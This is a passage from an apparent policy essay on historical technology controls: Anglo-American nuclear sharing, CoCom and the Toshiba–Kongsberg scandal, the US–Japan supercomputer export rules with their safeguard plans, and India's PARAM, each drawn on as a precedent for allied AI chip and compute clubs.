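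British authorities judged the W58, the American warhead for the Polaris missile, unsafe in several respects and fitted a hybrid of American and British parts instead. The United States used the W58 on its own missiles. Sharing designs had given Britain better weapons and let it inspect American work, but each government kept applying its own safety standard.

### Why sharing resumed in 1958

Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, a day after the Eisenhower administration obtained a change to US law. The agreement lets each government give the other information needed to improve its weapon designs, and it provides for the United States to supply materials and non-nuclear parts. In the preamble, the two governments base their cooperation partly on both having made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" (International Panel on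 Fissile Materials, *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*). Congress had put the same condition into the amended law, so an ally without bombs could not get help designing them. Within a year Washington signed narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

This condition rewarded the behaviour that the McMahon Act had tried to prevent, but it made sense for Washington. Once Britain had the bomb, refusing to share could no longer stop it from becoming a nuclear power, and sharing would not create another. In September 1958 American specialists also found British developments that greatly interested them, so the asset Anderson had called dwindling had grown again.

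The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, also contributed to the change in American policy. The rocket that launched it in October 1957 could also carry a warhead to the United States, and American politicians became keener on allies with nuclear weapons. Britain's 1952 test had failed to restore full sharing. Britain's hydrogen bomb tests and Sputnik came within months of each other, so the change in policy cannot be credited to the British tests alone.

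Britain may also have gained from looking more capable than it was. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that the tests had as much to do with impressing Washington as with building a genuine hydrogen bomb. The disappointing results of mid-1957 support that view. But by September 1958 American experts had examined the British designs in detail and found that they were real hydrogen bombs, though rather dated. So a bluff may have helped open the negotiations, but it can't explain why the exchange continued.

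The agreement's rules mostly concern secrecy. Each government must protect what it receives to an agreed standard, keep nuclear material physically secure, and get the other's permission before passing anything to a third country. The permission requirement is a denial rule. The security requirements count as a safety norm because they bind the members' own conduct, but they mainly cover what the two governments exchange.

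Access also reduced Britain's independence. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) examines the Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958, which set out how London and Washington would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces armed with American warheads. Jones argues that the agreement reveals much about the nature of Britain's claimed nuclear independence. Violet Club was the last warhead of entirely British design that the country deployed. Britain had earned access by running a parallel programme, but that access made the programme much less separate.

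### France, and allies refused access today

France was excluded for longer than Britain. It created an atomic energy commission in October 1945, began a military programme in 1952 and tested a bomb in February 1960, according to Martins, in *Deterrence*. The French government regarded the 1958 change in American law as a favour to Britain and kept its own programme national. In January 1963 President Charles de Gaulle turned down an American offer of the Polaris missiles that Britain had just accepted. The United States proposed nuclear cooperation in 1973, fifteen years after its agreement with Britain. By then France had a force that did not depend on American permission, and its governments meant to keep it independent. De Gaulle valued independence for its own sake, so earlier sharing might not have changed French policy, but the long exclusion gave him good reason to distrust a late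 offer.

The British case suggests that an ally refused access to AI today could gain it by building enough capability of its own that the United States would benefit from sharing. *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), in The Economist, made the comparison with the McMahon Act after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who doubts that a government unwilling to share a model would sell an ally enough chips to train an equivalent one. Britain in 1947 had scientists who had worked on the American bomb and did not need American factories to build its own, whereas most allies now would need American processors to train their own models.

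The standard an ally has to reach can rise while it is catching up. Britain's atomic bomb impressed Washington less once the United States had a hydrogen bomb. AI models improve much faster than warheads did, so an ally that trained a model two years behind the frontier might likewise have little to offer in exchange for American cooperation.

A country can gain access to another country's technology more cheaply than by building its own, for example by accepting inspections, as later buyers of civilian nuclear technology did. In 1948, four years before it tested its first bomb, Britain obtained some American information in exchange for uranium. The Netherlands could similarly bargain for access with its chip-printing machines, and South Korea with its high-bandwidth memory, without first training frontier models of their own.

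## CoCom, the Cold War export committee, 1949–1994

While the McMahon Act kept Britain out of American weapons research, the two governments worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union. The committee met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. CoCom resembles today's chip coalitions more closely than the other older regimes do, because its controls targeted a named adversary.

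### A committee without a treaty

British and French officials, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, led the negotiations with other European governments in 1949. According to Casey, American officials were glad to let them lead because they thought other Europeans would follow more readily. The committee began with the United States, Canada and several western European countries. Japan joined in 1952 (Aoi, 2016, *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*). By the end the committee had seventeen members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (Evans, 2014, *Revising export control lists*).

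No treaty bound CoCom's members. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement" because members had no legal duty to follow its decisions and faced no joint penalty for ignoring them. They kept CoCom secret until 1953, when the American government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share. Some European governments might have found a public embargo politically impossible, and secrecy let them deny taking part if Moscow threatened to retaliate.

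Members agreed on three control lists, one for nuclear items, one for munitions and one for industrial dual-use goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list. Every member had to agree before an item went on a list or came off it. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it usually had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could veto. Governments could approve sales of some less sensitive goods themselves.

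National authorities handled everything else. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, and its customs officers and police enforced them. For sales between Western countries, the buyer's government could certify that the goods would not be re-exported without its approval. The committee had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who wanted stricter controls, complained that it had copied its reports on a hand-cranked duplicating machine.

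### The break over China

After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a parallel China Committee in 1952 and embargoed more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the China differential. It widened in 1954, when CoCom shortened its Soviet lists but left the Chinese ones unchanged, as Kalijarvi (1957) reported to the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*.

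British, Japanese, French and West German traders wanted the Chinese market, and their governments objected in principle to controlling trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet bloc. They also had a practical objection, since China could already get many embargoed goods through other countries. In May 1957 France proposed ending this differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items if members tightened controls on the rest. A majority, including the United States, then backed a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957).

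On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He said he expected most other members to follow (Hansard, 1957). The British called the stricter controls on China, known as the differential, "a vexatious anomaly", Time reported, and Norway relaxed its controls the same week. The other allies abandoned the differential that year, while the United States kept its own embargo on China into the 1970s.

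The episode shows the limits of a dominant member's power in a voluntary club. The United States could keep its own market closed but could not hold its allies to a rule they no longer believed in. Britain stayed in CoCom throughout and kept applying the Soviet lists, so the club survived the split with the loss of one rule.

The stakes were also small relative to the quarrel. The CIA estimated that ending the differential everywhere except in the United States would save China about $35 million a year. Much of China's extra cost came from sending goods overland instead of by sea and from paying premiums for clandestine purchases. The controls had made foreign goods more expensive for China but had not stopped it from getting them.

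### Exceptions and American re-export rules

Exceptions let members loosen the embargo without changing the lists. In 1956 they approved $79 million of exceptions for China, many under a procedure that required a member only to notify the others afterwards. *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (The Press, 1957) reported that Britain was using exceptions more and more, and argued that the goods would not add to communist military strength. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union.

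Members suspected one another of using vetoes to protect their own exporters. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most. A panel convened by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, looked for evidence that Washington used the process to gain a commercial advantage. It found none, according to the Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), though it was an American panel judging its own government.

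CoCom's approval process could reward concealment. In a 1976 case, the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because French firms were already selling similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. The French exporters had never sought CoCom's approval, and France would not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American request and the company lost the order.

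The unanimity rule also weakened the embargo. The panel warned that because a single objection could keep an item on the list, governments might keep professing support for controls they thought pointless and then enforce them laxly. The panel wanted to keep unanimity for new controls but let members remove items with less than full agreement. It also reported that many European and Asian officials thought the list was too long to police.

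The United States did not rely on its allies' enforcement. It was the only member that required foreign companies to get American permission before reselling certain American products, or goods that contained American parts. Western Europeans resented this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In 1982 the United States went further, trying to stop European firms from using American technology on a gas pipeline from Siberia, which provoked an open quarrel with its closest allies. The panel thought the re-export rules were insulting and also ineffective, because by then the allies were making equally advanced goods themselves.

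### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

The worst known breach of the rules involved no American goods, so the re-export rules could not have prevented it. The Soviet navy had learned from John Walker, a US Navy man who spied for Moscow, that American listening devices could track its submarines by their propeller noise. It then looked for Western machine tools that could make quieter propellers.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed through trading firms to supply four large milling machines to the Soviet Union. Each was worth $4 million to $5 million and had nine axes, the independent directions in which a machine can move while cutting a curved blade. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, according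 to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, so the companies told their governments that the machines had only two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, licensed the sale without questioning it, and nobody noticed that the machines shipped were not the ones on the permit. Some of the equipment ended up in a naval shipyard near Leningrad.

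Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the deal until 1985. Accounts of how they discovered it conflict, but in none of them did CoCom's own checks uncover it. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of one of the trading firms demanded money for his silence and, when nobody paid, wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they pieced it together from a series of clues. In King's College London's account, one clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

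A Norwegian police inquiry found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also named suspected firms in France, West Germany and Italy, the newspaper reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

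A Detroit newspaper broke the story in April 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn and introduced several bills against both companies. The Senate voted 78 to 19 against a permanent ban on their products but approved a ban of two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed it, fearing that allies would retaliate and lose interest in CoCom if Washington alone decided whom to punish. Large American companies also lobbied against it because they depended on Toshiba parts. Apple, for example, bought a printer that only Toshiba made. Congress still included sanctions in its 1988 trade act.

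One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new defences. Japan disputed the American view of the damage. The Soviet Union had also improved its submarines independently, so nobody could say precisely how much quieter the machines had made its fleet.

### Whether the scandal raised standards

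Japan responded quickly. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that they had known of the sale. The government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and then rewrote its export law. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington consultancy, described the changes in a study published by the National Academies.

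| | Before the affair | After the 1987 reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for restricting exports | Economic | Economic, or international peace and security |
| Longest prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
| Largest fine | 1 million yen or 3 times the shipment's value | 2 million yen or 5 times the shipment's value |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
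| Attempted illegal exports | No penalty | Punishable |
| MITI export control staff | 40 | 103 |

Before this change in legal grounds, Japan had applied CoCom's rules for eighteen years through powers that a court had said it lacked. In 1969 MITI had refused to let an association send 19 items to a trade exhibition in China because of CoCom's rules. A Tokyo court ruled the refusal illegal, since the law let the ministry restrict exports only for economic reasons. MITI kept enforcing the rules, and companies rarely challenged it. No other member appears to have made Japan fix the law.

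MITI also asked exporters to police themselves, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. Norway shut Kongsberg's trading company, planned to expand its tiny licensing staff by half, and proposed raising the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. Some Kongsberg employees had already escaped trial because of the two-year limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Rejects Sanctions Against Norway* reported that Secretary of State George Shultz accepted these changes and opposed sanctions.

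A scandal inside a club can therefore raise members' standards, but publicity and American pressure probably did more than the breach itself. Some years earlier, Japan had sold the Soviet Union an 80,000-ton floating dock despite its own Defence Agency's warning that the dock had military uses, and no comparable reform followed. Until 1987 the United States had generally overlooked its allies' evasions for fear that pressing them would break up the committee. Japan changed its law once the breach was on front pages and Toshiba's American sales were at risk.

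Only the standards for catching illegal exports rose. In November, Multinational Monitor (1987) noted that the scandal had also strengthened opponents of a campaign in Washington to loosen controls. If an AI club's only common rule were a ban on chip sales, a smuggling scandal would probably bring more inspectors and longer sentences but would give members no new reason to test their own models.

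### Why members complied, and why they stopped

Scholars and officials disagree about why governments with growing trade interests kept to a voluntary embargo for over forty years. The National Academies panel emphasised the shared threat, arguing that members disputed the scope and means of control but never seriously questioned that Soviet use of Western technology was a military danger. The timing broadly supports this view. Controls expanded after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, shrank in the mid-1950s, and tightened again after the invasion of Afghanistan.

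But members disagreed about what the threat justified. Evans draws on the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's distinction between "economic warfare", which denied the Soviet Union anything that would strengthen its economy, and a "strategic embargo" on goods with direct military value. Washington often favoured economic warfare, while the Europeans preferred the narrower embargo. Europeans had more to lose, since trade with the Soviet bloc made up 2–6% of the larger European countries' trade in the early 1980s and under 2% of American exports. Finkler, Boezer and colleagues (1990), in *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment*, similarly found that Americans treated the controls mainly as defence policy and many allies treated them as trade policy.

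American pressure partly explains why reluctant allies accepted stricter controls than they wanted. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A US government report in 1953 denied that Washington had forced controls on its allies, but the agency that wrote it was defending its own work. Stronger evidence against simple coercion is that the break of 1957 happened while the Battle Act was in force. In a later National Security Council meeting, whose record ICAAD has put online, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recalled the bitterness of that dispute and warned that an isolated American position on trade would seriously endanger relations with NATO allies.

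Aid and technology could also serve as rewards. Washington wanted to send advanced equipment to western Europe to help it rebuild, but needed to know that the equipment would not be re-exported to the Soviet Union. An ally that joined the controls could therefore receive more of it. This inducement was strongest when Europe was poor, and it weakened as European and Japanese firms caught up with American ones.

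Mastanduno also argued that each government feared giving up a sale only for a neighbour to make it, and that CoCom's meetings kept members informed about what the others would refuse to sell. This helps to explain how CoCom could last without penalties, provided members were mostly honest with one another. They were not always honest, as the French presses and Norwegian milling devices show.

Of these explanations, only the shared threat accounts well for CoCom's end. In 1990 members dropped whole categories of goods from the lists and began to treat eastern European countries as partners in export control instead of targets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many members were keen to escape American dominance over their exports, as Evans notes. The members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994, but they still valued common lists and later carried them into a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

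### What the rules covered, and Soviet copying

CoCom's common rules denied technology to adversaries but set no terms for how any member designed, tested or secured its own weapons, computers or machine tools. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the controls to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on better technology than its adversaries had. In the race model, a lead is useful because the leader can use it to take precautions, but CoCom's members wanted theirs for military advantage. The rules came closest to governing members' own conduct through licensing offices and company compliance programmes, which dealt only with exports.

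Members shared information, mostly about sales. Governments saw product and buyer details in one another's exception requests, an enforcement subcommittee compared national procedures, and from the mid-1980s a group of military experts assessed which technologies mattered to the Soviet Union. Smaller governments relied on industry advisers to judge the requests, and other governments suspected those advisers of picking up useful commercial intelligence. None of these channels was set up to share knowledge about accidents or safer designs.

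The Soviet bloc copied Western technology. Wrubel cites reports that the Soviet RIAD mainframes duplicated IBM's 360 and 370 series and that the AGAT personal computer copied the Apple II. American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. Copying let Soviet engineers avoid much of the cost of development, so it was less wasteful than Britain's effort to build the atomic bomb alone.

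It is harder to show that denial caused the copying. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb before CoCom existed, and a government that planned its own industry would have wanted its own computers even with open trade. The CIA found that Soviet agencies also gathered technology from open publications, scientific exchanges and legal purchases. Soviet buyers increasingly sought manufacturing know-how, which suggests that they wanted to make products at home whether or not they could import them.

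Denial probably had more effect on how, and how quickly, the Soviet Union obtained technology. Finkler and colleagues concluded that controls could not completely block a determined adversary but could slow the leakage. The propeller machines fit that judgement. Soviet planners badly wanted a tool that CoCom's members would not openly sell, and they looked for a Western firm willing to break the rules before trying to build an equivalent.

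## The US–Japan supercomputer controls, from 1984

CoCom tried to keep a long list of products from the communist countries. In 1984 the United States and Japan made a separate agreement that covered only supercomputers and applied to buyers almost everywhere else. Governments and companies used supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, to forecast the weather, design aircraft, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. American and Japanese firms made nearly all of them, much as a few firms in allied countries now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the agreement is the closest precedent for a compute club.

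### The 1984 and 1991 arrangements

The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and the US government could control their spread by itself until Japanese firms began to compete in the early 1980s. According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government, the US and Japanese governments then spent seven years coordinating exports of the ten or so most powerful machines, which they listed by name. They added a new model if it could do more than 100 million arithmetic operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, call this the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers in order to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

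Washington published no rules. The Commerce Department settled the conditions for each sale informally with the few manufacturers, who came to think its decisions arbitrary. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), they also complained that Japan enforced the guidelines more laxly, which let its firms sell in markets closed to American firms. The manufacturers were competing with those Japanese firms, and outsiders could not check the complaint because the terms were unpublished.

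In June 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a figure calculated with a formula that estimates a computer's speed from its hardware. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced that each government had promised to consult the other before every sale to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications, so it could see what the other's firms planned to sell before delivery, whereas CoCom's members had learned of some of one another's sales only from the police.

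The conditions depended on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan placed no controls on sales to each other and few on sales to close allies such as Britain and France. Buyers in South Korea or Sweden had to submit a plan for keeping the machine secure. In riskier countries, the buyer's government also had to certify the plan. Buyers in countries such as Iran faced every requirement and would usually be refused anyway. The two suppliers set these conditions for foreign buyers and imposed none on American or Japanese laboratories.

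The agreement did not bind several European firms that seemed ready to enter the supercomputer market, and the White House said it would seek their governments' cooperation.

### What a buyer had to sign

The buyer's promises went into a security safeguard plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reported that the 1991 requirements included constant monitoring, inspection of programs, and limits on who could use the machine and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, gives a later standard version, from about 2006, in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. It also published a sample plan for a fictional company that wanted a server.

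1. The buyer promised to use the computer only for approved purposes, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles and drones that could carry them.
2. It could not pass the machine to anyone else, or upgrade it or link it to other machines to make it faster, without American permission.
3. It kept the computer in a secure building and ran software that admitted only authorised users and logged what they did.
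4. Its security staff monitored the system around the clock, approved every user, changed passwords at unpredictable intervals and removed any program that broke the licence conditions.
5. Citizens of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the machine, in person or over a network, without American approval. Commercial buyers had only to keep them from programming it.
6. Nobody could run programs on it remotely unless Washington had agreed.
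7. The buyer reported suspected breaches at once, kept usage records for at least two years, and let American officials inspect at short notice. Inspectors could analyse the programs, compare the logs with the approved uses and check the users.

For sales to universities or military buyers, and for especially powerful machines, the buyer's government usually had to certify the plan and deliver it to the American embassy. The seller could help with everything except the delivery, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

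Much of this has returned in rules for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security still requires safeguard plans for some computer exports. Its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* cover foreign data centres that want standing approval to receive American chips. Operators must have a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. The data-centre audits in Belfield's proposal for an AI club would serve the same purpose as the old inspections.

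The treatment of remote access may be the most useful part of the controls for AI, because many developers rent chips over a network. The standard plan restricted "computational access", which it defined as the ability to create, load or run a program. A bank clerk entering transactions into an approved program did not have computational access. Under the same definition, a company that rents chips to train a model would need permission, and a person typing questions into a chatbot would not. The distinction would be less clear for people using AI agents that write and run code for them.

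Inspecting programs would be harder now, because a commercial data centre runs whatever thousands of customers send it, while a weather centre ran a modest number of programs for a known purpose.

Even with supercomputers, officials did little of the checking the plans allowed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, found that Commerce officials no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits, and regarded monitoring as the exporter's job. American officials visited some sites, but only to confirm that the machine was still there. Experts at government nuclear laboratories told the auditors that a user could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no computer training. China allowed no visits at all until 1998.

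### A threshold that kept rising

Computers improved so quickly that the two governments had to redefine "supercomputer" within three years. From 1996, the main limits in the US rules depended on the buyer's country.

| Year | Threshold, in millions of operations per second | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 | New models, by informal practice |
| 1991 | 195 | The US–Japan arrangement |
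| 1994 | 1,500 | The US–Japan arrangement |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Riskier countries, including China, India and Russia |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Riskier countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Riskier countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Riskier countries |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. The last increase followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular type of server with 32 Itaniums reached 190,000 Mtops.

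Washington usually pushed for the increases. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed 2,000 Mtops, but the two governments settled on 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to a Japanese protest, while Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the American government's own arms control agency. Both may have contributed.

The quarrel grew sharper in 1995. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article in Japan's largest newspaper, Yomiuri Shimbun, quoted a State Department memo that suggested ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a higher limit. *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reported that American manufacturers suspected Tokyo of stalling to protect its own firms from stronger competitors. In December an American official said that talks had ended successfully, but would not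 say whether Japan had accepted the new policy. The United States, the dominant member, had threatened to leave because its partner was too strict, whereas in CoCom's dispute over China it had resisted allies who wanted looser rules.

The new American policy sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners needed no licences. The second tier, which included most of Latin America and South-East Asia, needed them only for computers above 10,000 Mtops. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and others were in the third tier and faced the limits in the table. The fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Officials placed each country by six criteria, including its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation regimes and its relations with Washington. A government could therefore improve its position partly through its own conduct,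 and officials did move countries between tiers. Relations with Washington again weighed heavily when the United States sorted countries by chip access in 2025.

### Industry against the nonproliferation advocates

Computer makers argued that the controls cost them sales without keeping computers from anyone. An industry-backed group put the loss at $640 million and 12,240 jobs. Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop machines, complained that its products had an average life of 18 months, so a product could be outdated before a slow licence was approved.

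Opponents of nuclear proliferation replied that national security justified some delay. They also doubted that foreign competitors would take the business, because Japan had its own controls. They accused the administration of courting California, where many computer firms were based, before the 1996 election.

The advocates' best evidence came from the 1996 rules, which left exporters to decide whether a buyer in a riskier country was civilian. Washington approved 395 licences in 1995 and 42 in 1997. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that one of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories had bought several American supercomputers without a licence. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science, but the laboratory's website described its weapons work. An IBM subsidiary later paid an $8.5 million fine for illegal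 exports.

Congress then required companies to notify the government of every planned sale above 2,000 Mtops to the third tier, and required officials to inspect the machines afterwards. By January 2002 officials were about 700 inspections behind, partly because the law still covered computers that had become ordinary.

### Why a fixed number failed

The Stanford study explains that a threshold is useful only between two levels of computing power. The lower is the speed of the best machine that governments cannot realistically track, because manufacturers sell too many of them through too many dealers. The upper is the least computing power that a military project needs. The lower level rises as ordinary computers improve, while the upper tends to fall as programmers find more efficient methods. Eventually they meet, and a buyer can do the work on a machine that nobody controls.

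In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the first level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The lowest large cluster of military uses they could identify began at about 7,000, so the room for a useful threshold below that cluster would disappear in about two years. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the study also found nuclear weapons could already be designed with less computing power than governments could control.

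The early controls had worked because supercomputers were huge, rare and dependent on the maker's engineers. Later machines combined many cheap processors, and the owner of a high-end workstation could make it faster by switching it off and adding processor boards. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) pointed out in *High-Performance Computing* that processors were almost impossible to track, since hundreds would fit in a suitcase. Writing the software to make processors work together was much harder than obtaining them.

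A threshold for a single machine also missed clusters, in which a buyer links many ordinary computers to work on one problem. Officials tried to deal with this by counting what the buyer already owned, which helped only when somebody applied for a licence. A customer with a 69,000 Mtops system who wanted to add 140,000 Mtops had to apply for a licence for 209,000 Mtops in total.

GAO thought the administration had loosened the controls too readily. It found that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence for its claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what tracking them would cost. It also found that riskier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from unrestricted foreign sources. The Japanese and German governments said they controlled sales above that level to specified destinations. On this evidence, Washington loosened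 the rules somewhat sooner than technology forced it to.

Advances in technology would soon have forced governments to change the controls anyway. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. President Clinton had called for an end to the controls in January 2001 because they lacked a meaningful measure of performance, and in December 2005 governments agreed to replace Mtops with a new formula. AI chip controls that rely on a speed limit face the same two trends, as ordinary products get faster and measures of speed become less meaningful.

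### India's Cray

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. After a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The machine would cost $15 million and be the first of its kind sold to a non-Western country. Eleven months later a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the United States would release a Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24. The minister said the smaller machine met India's needs and used identical processors.

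The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. Geospatial World reports that a US-appointed gatekeeper watched who came in and what they ran. Indian engineers could not use the machine to process radar images, which took 12 to 18 hours each on their own computer. Staff also turned away scientists who wanted it for work on a fighter aircraft and missiles. The safeguards therefore worked, but civilian scientists resented them too.

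A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. Cray built the machine in about 1990, but the US government wanted Cray's staff stationed at the institute and India refused. After two years of argument, India withdrew in December 1992. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), a summary of a Washington Post report, describes the $10 million computer stripped on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray used its internal parts to test spare parts.

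JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel* reported that Israel's Technion university could not buy a supercomputer even though it had offered to let American officials inspect the machine at any time without notice. Like India, Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### PARAM and what it could do

In August 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and about $12 million, less than the price of the weather Cray. C-DAC aimed to build a machine with a peak speed of one billion operations per second. India's best computers at the time ran at less than 10 million.

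C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 on time and within budget in August 1991. It linked 256 transputers, British processors designed to work in groups. In theory it met the target, but Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* reports that it sustained only 100 million to 200 million operations per second on real problems. That is roughly the theoretical peak of the original Cray-1 of the 1970s. The next model, with faster Intel processors, matched that performance with only 16 of its main computing units. C-DAC's engineers had written more than a million lines of software.

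PARAM sold well because, at about $350,000, it cost a small fraction of what most Crays did. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought it, as did two research institutes in Russia. But it remained slower than the leading machines. India did not let American officials test it, but in 1998 they believed the latest PARAM ran at about 2,000 Mtops, while Japanese and American firms were competing to sell systems of 20,000 and more.

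### Did refusal cause the programme?

India decided on a national programme in 1987, before Cray had built the Bangalore machine, and finished the first PARAM more than a year before the Bangalore sale collapsed. The failed sale therefore can't have been the origin of PARAM, though American trade groups blamed it for creating a competitor to Cray.

The delays in obtaining the weather Cray are a better candidate. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, names them as a major motive for the programme, along with a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. India would probably have started some programme anyway, since its engineers had already built a small four-processor computer in 1986 and Japan had built supercomputers without being cut off from them. But the delays gave India a deadline and a target. The American restrictions had more influence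 on India's nuclear and defence laboratories, which developed their own supercomputers because the conditions barred them from using a Cray.

Supporters of the controls argued that refusal had still worked. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against nuclear proliferation, said that India's having to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Others claimed that the delay had held back India's secret nuclear weapons work. A 1998 US Department of Energy study gives that claim limited support. It found that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers, but that India could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops once it had data from its nuclear tests that May. Denial before 1998 could have slowed refinements but could hardly have prevented a bomb.

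PARAM was also less independent than it looked, because C-DAC imported all its chips. The supercomputer controls covered finished machines but not the processors. Today's controls cover AI chips, so a country subject to them could not copy India's method with the best processors.

India soon regained access to American computers. IBM installed a computer at the Bangalore institute in 1994 that could do 1.4 billion operations per second, and had upgraded it to 5.8 billion by June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*. C-DAC still kept building PARAMs, and its second programme aimed for a machine a thousand times faster than the first.

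## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1974

American officials did little to check how foreign buyers used their supercomputers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group handled the same problem better. Its members agreed to sell only to countries that admitted international inspectors, and they applied the same terms to one another's purchases. Of the five older regimes, it best supports the idea that suppliers can spread safety norms.

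### A club that crossed the Cold War

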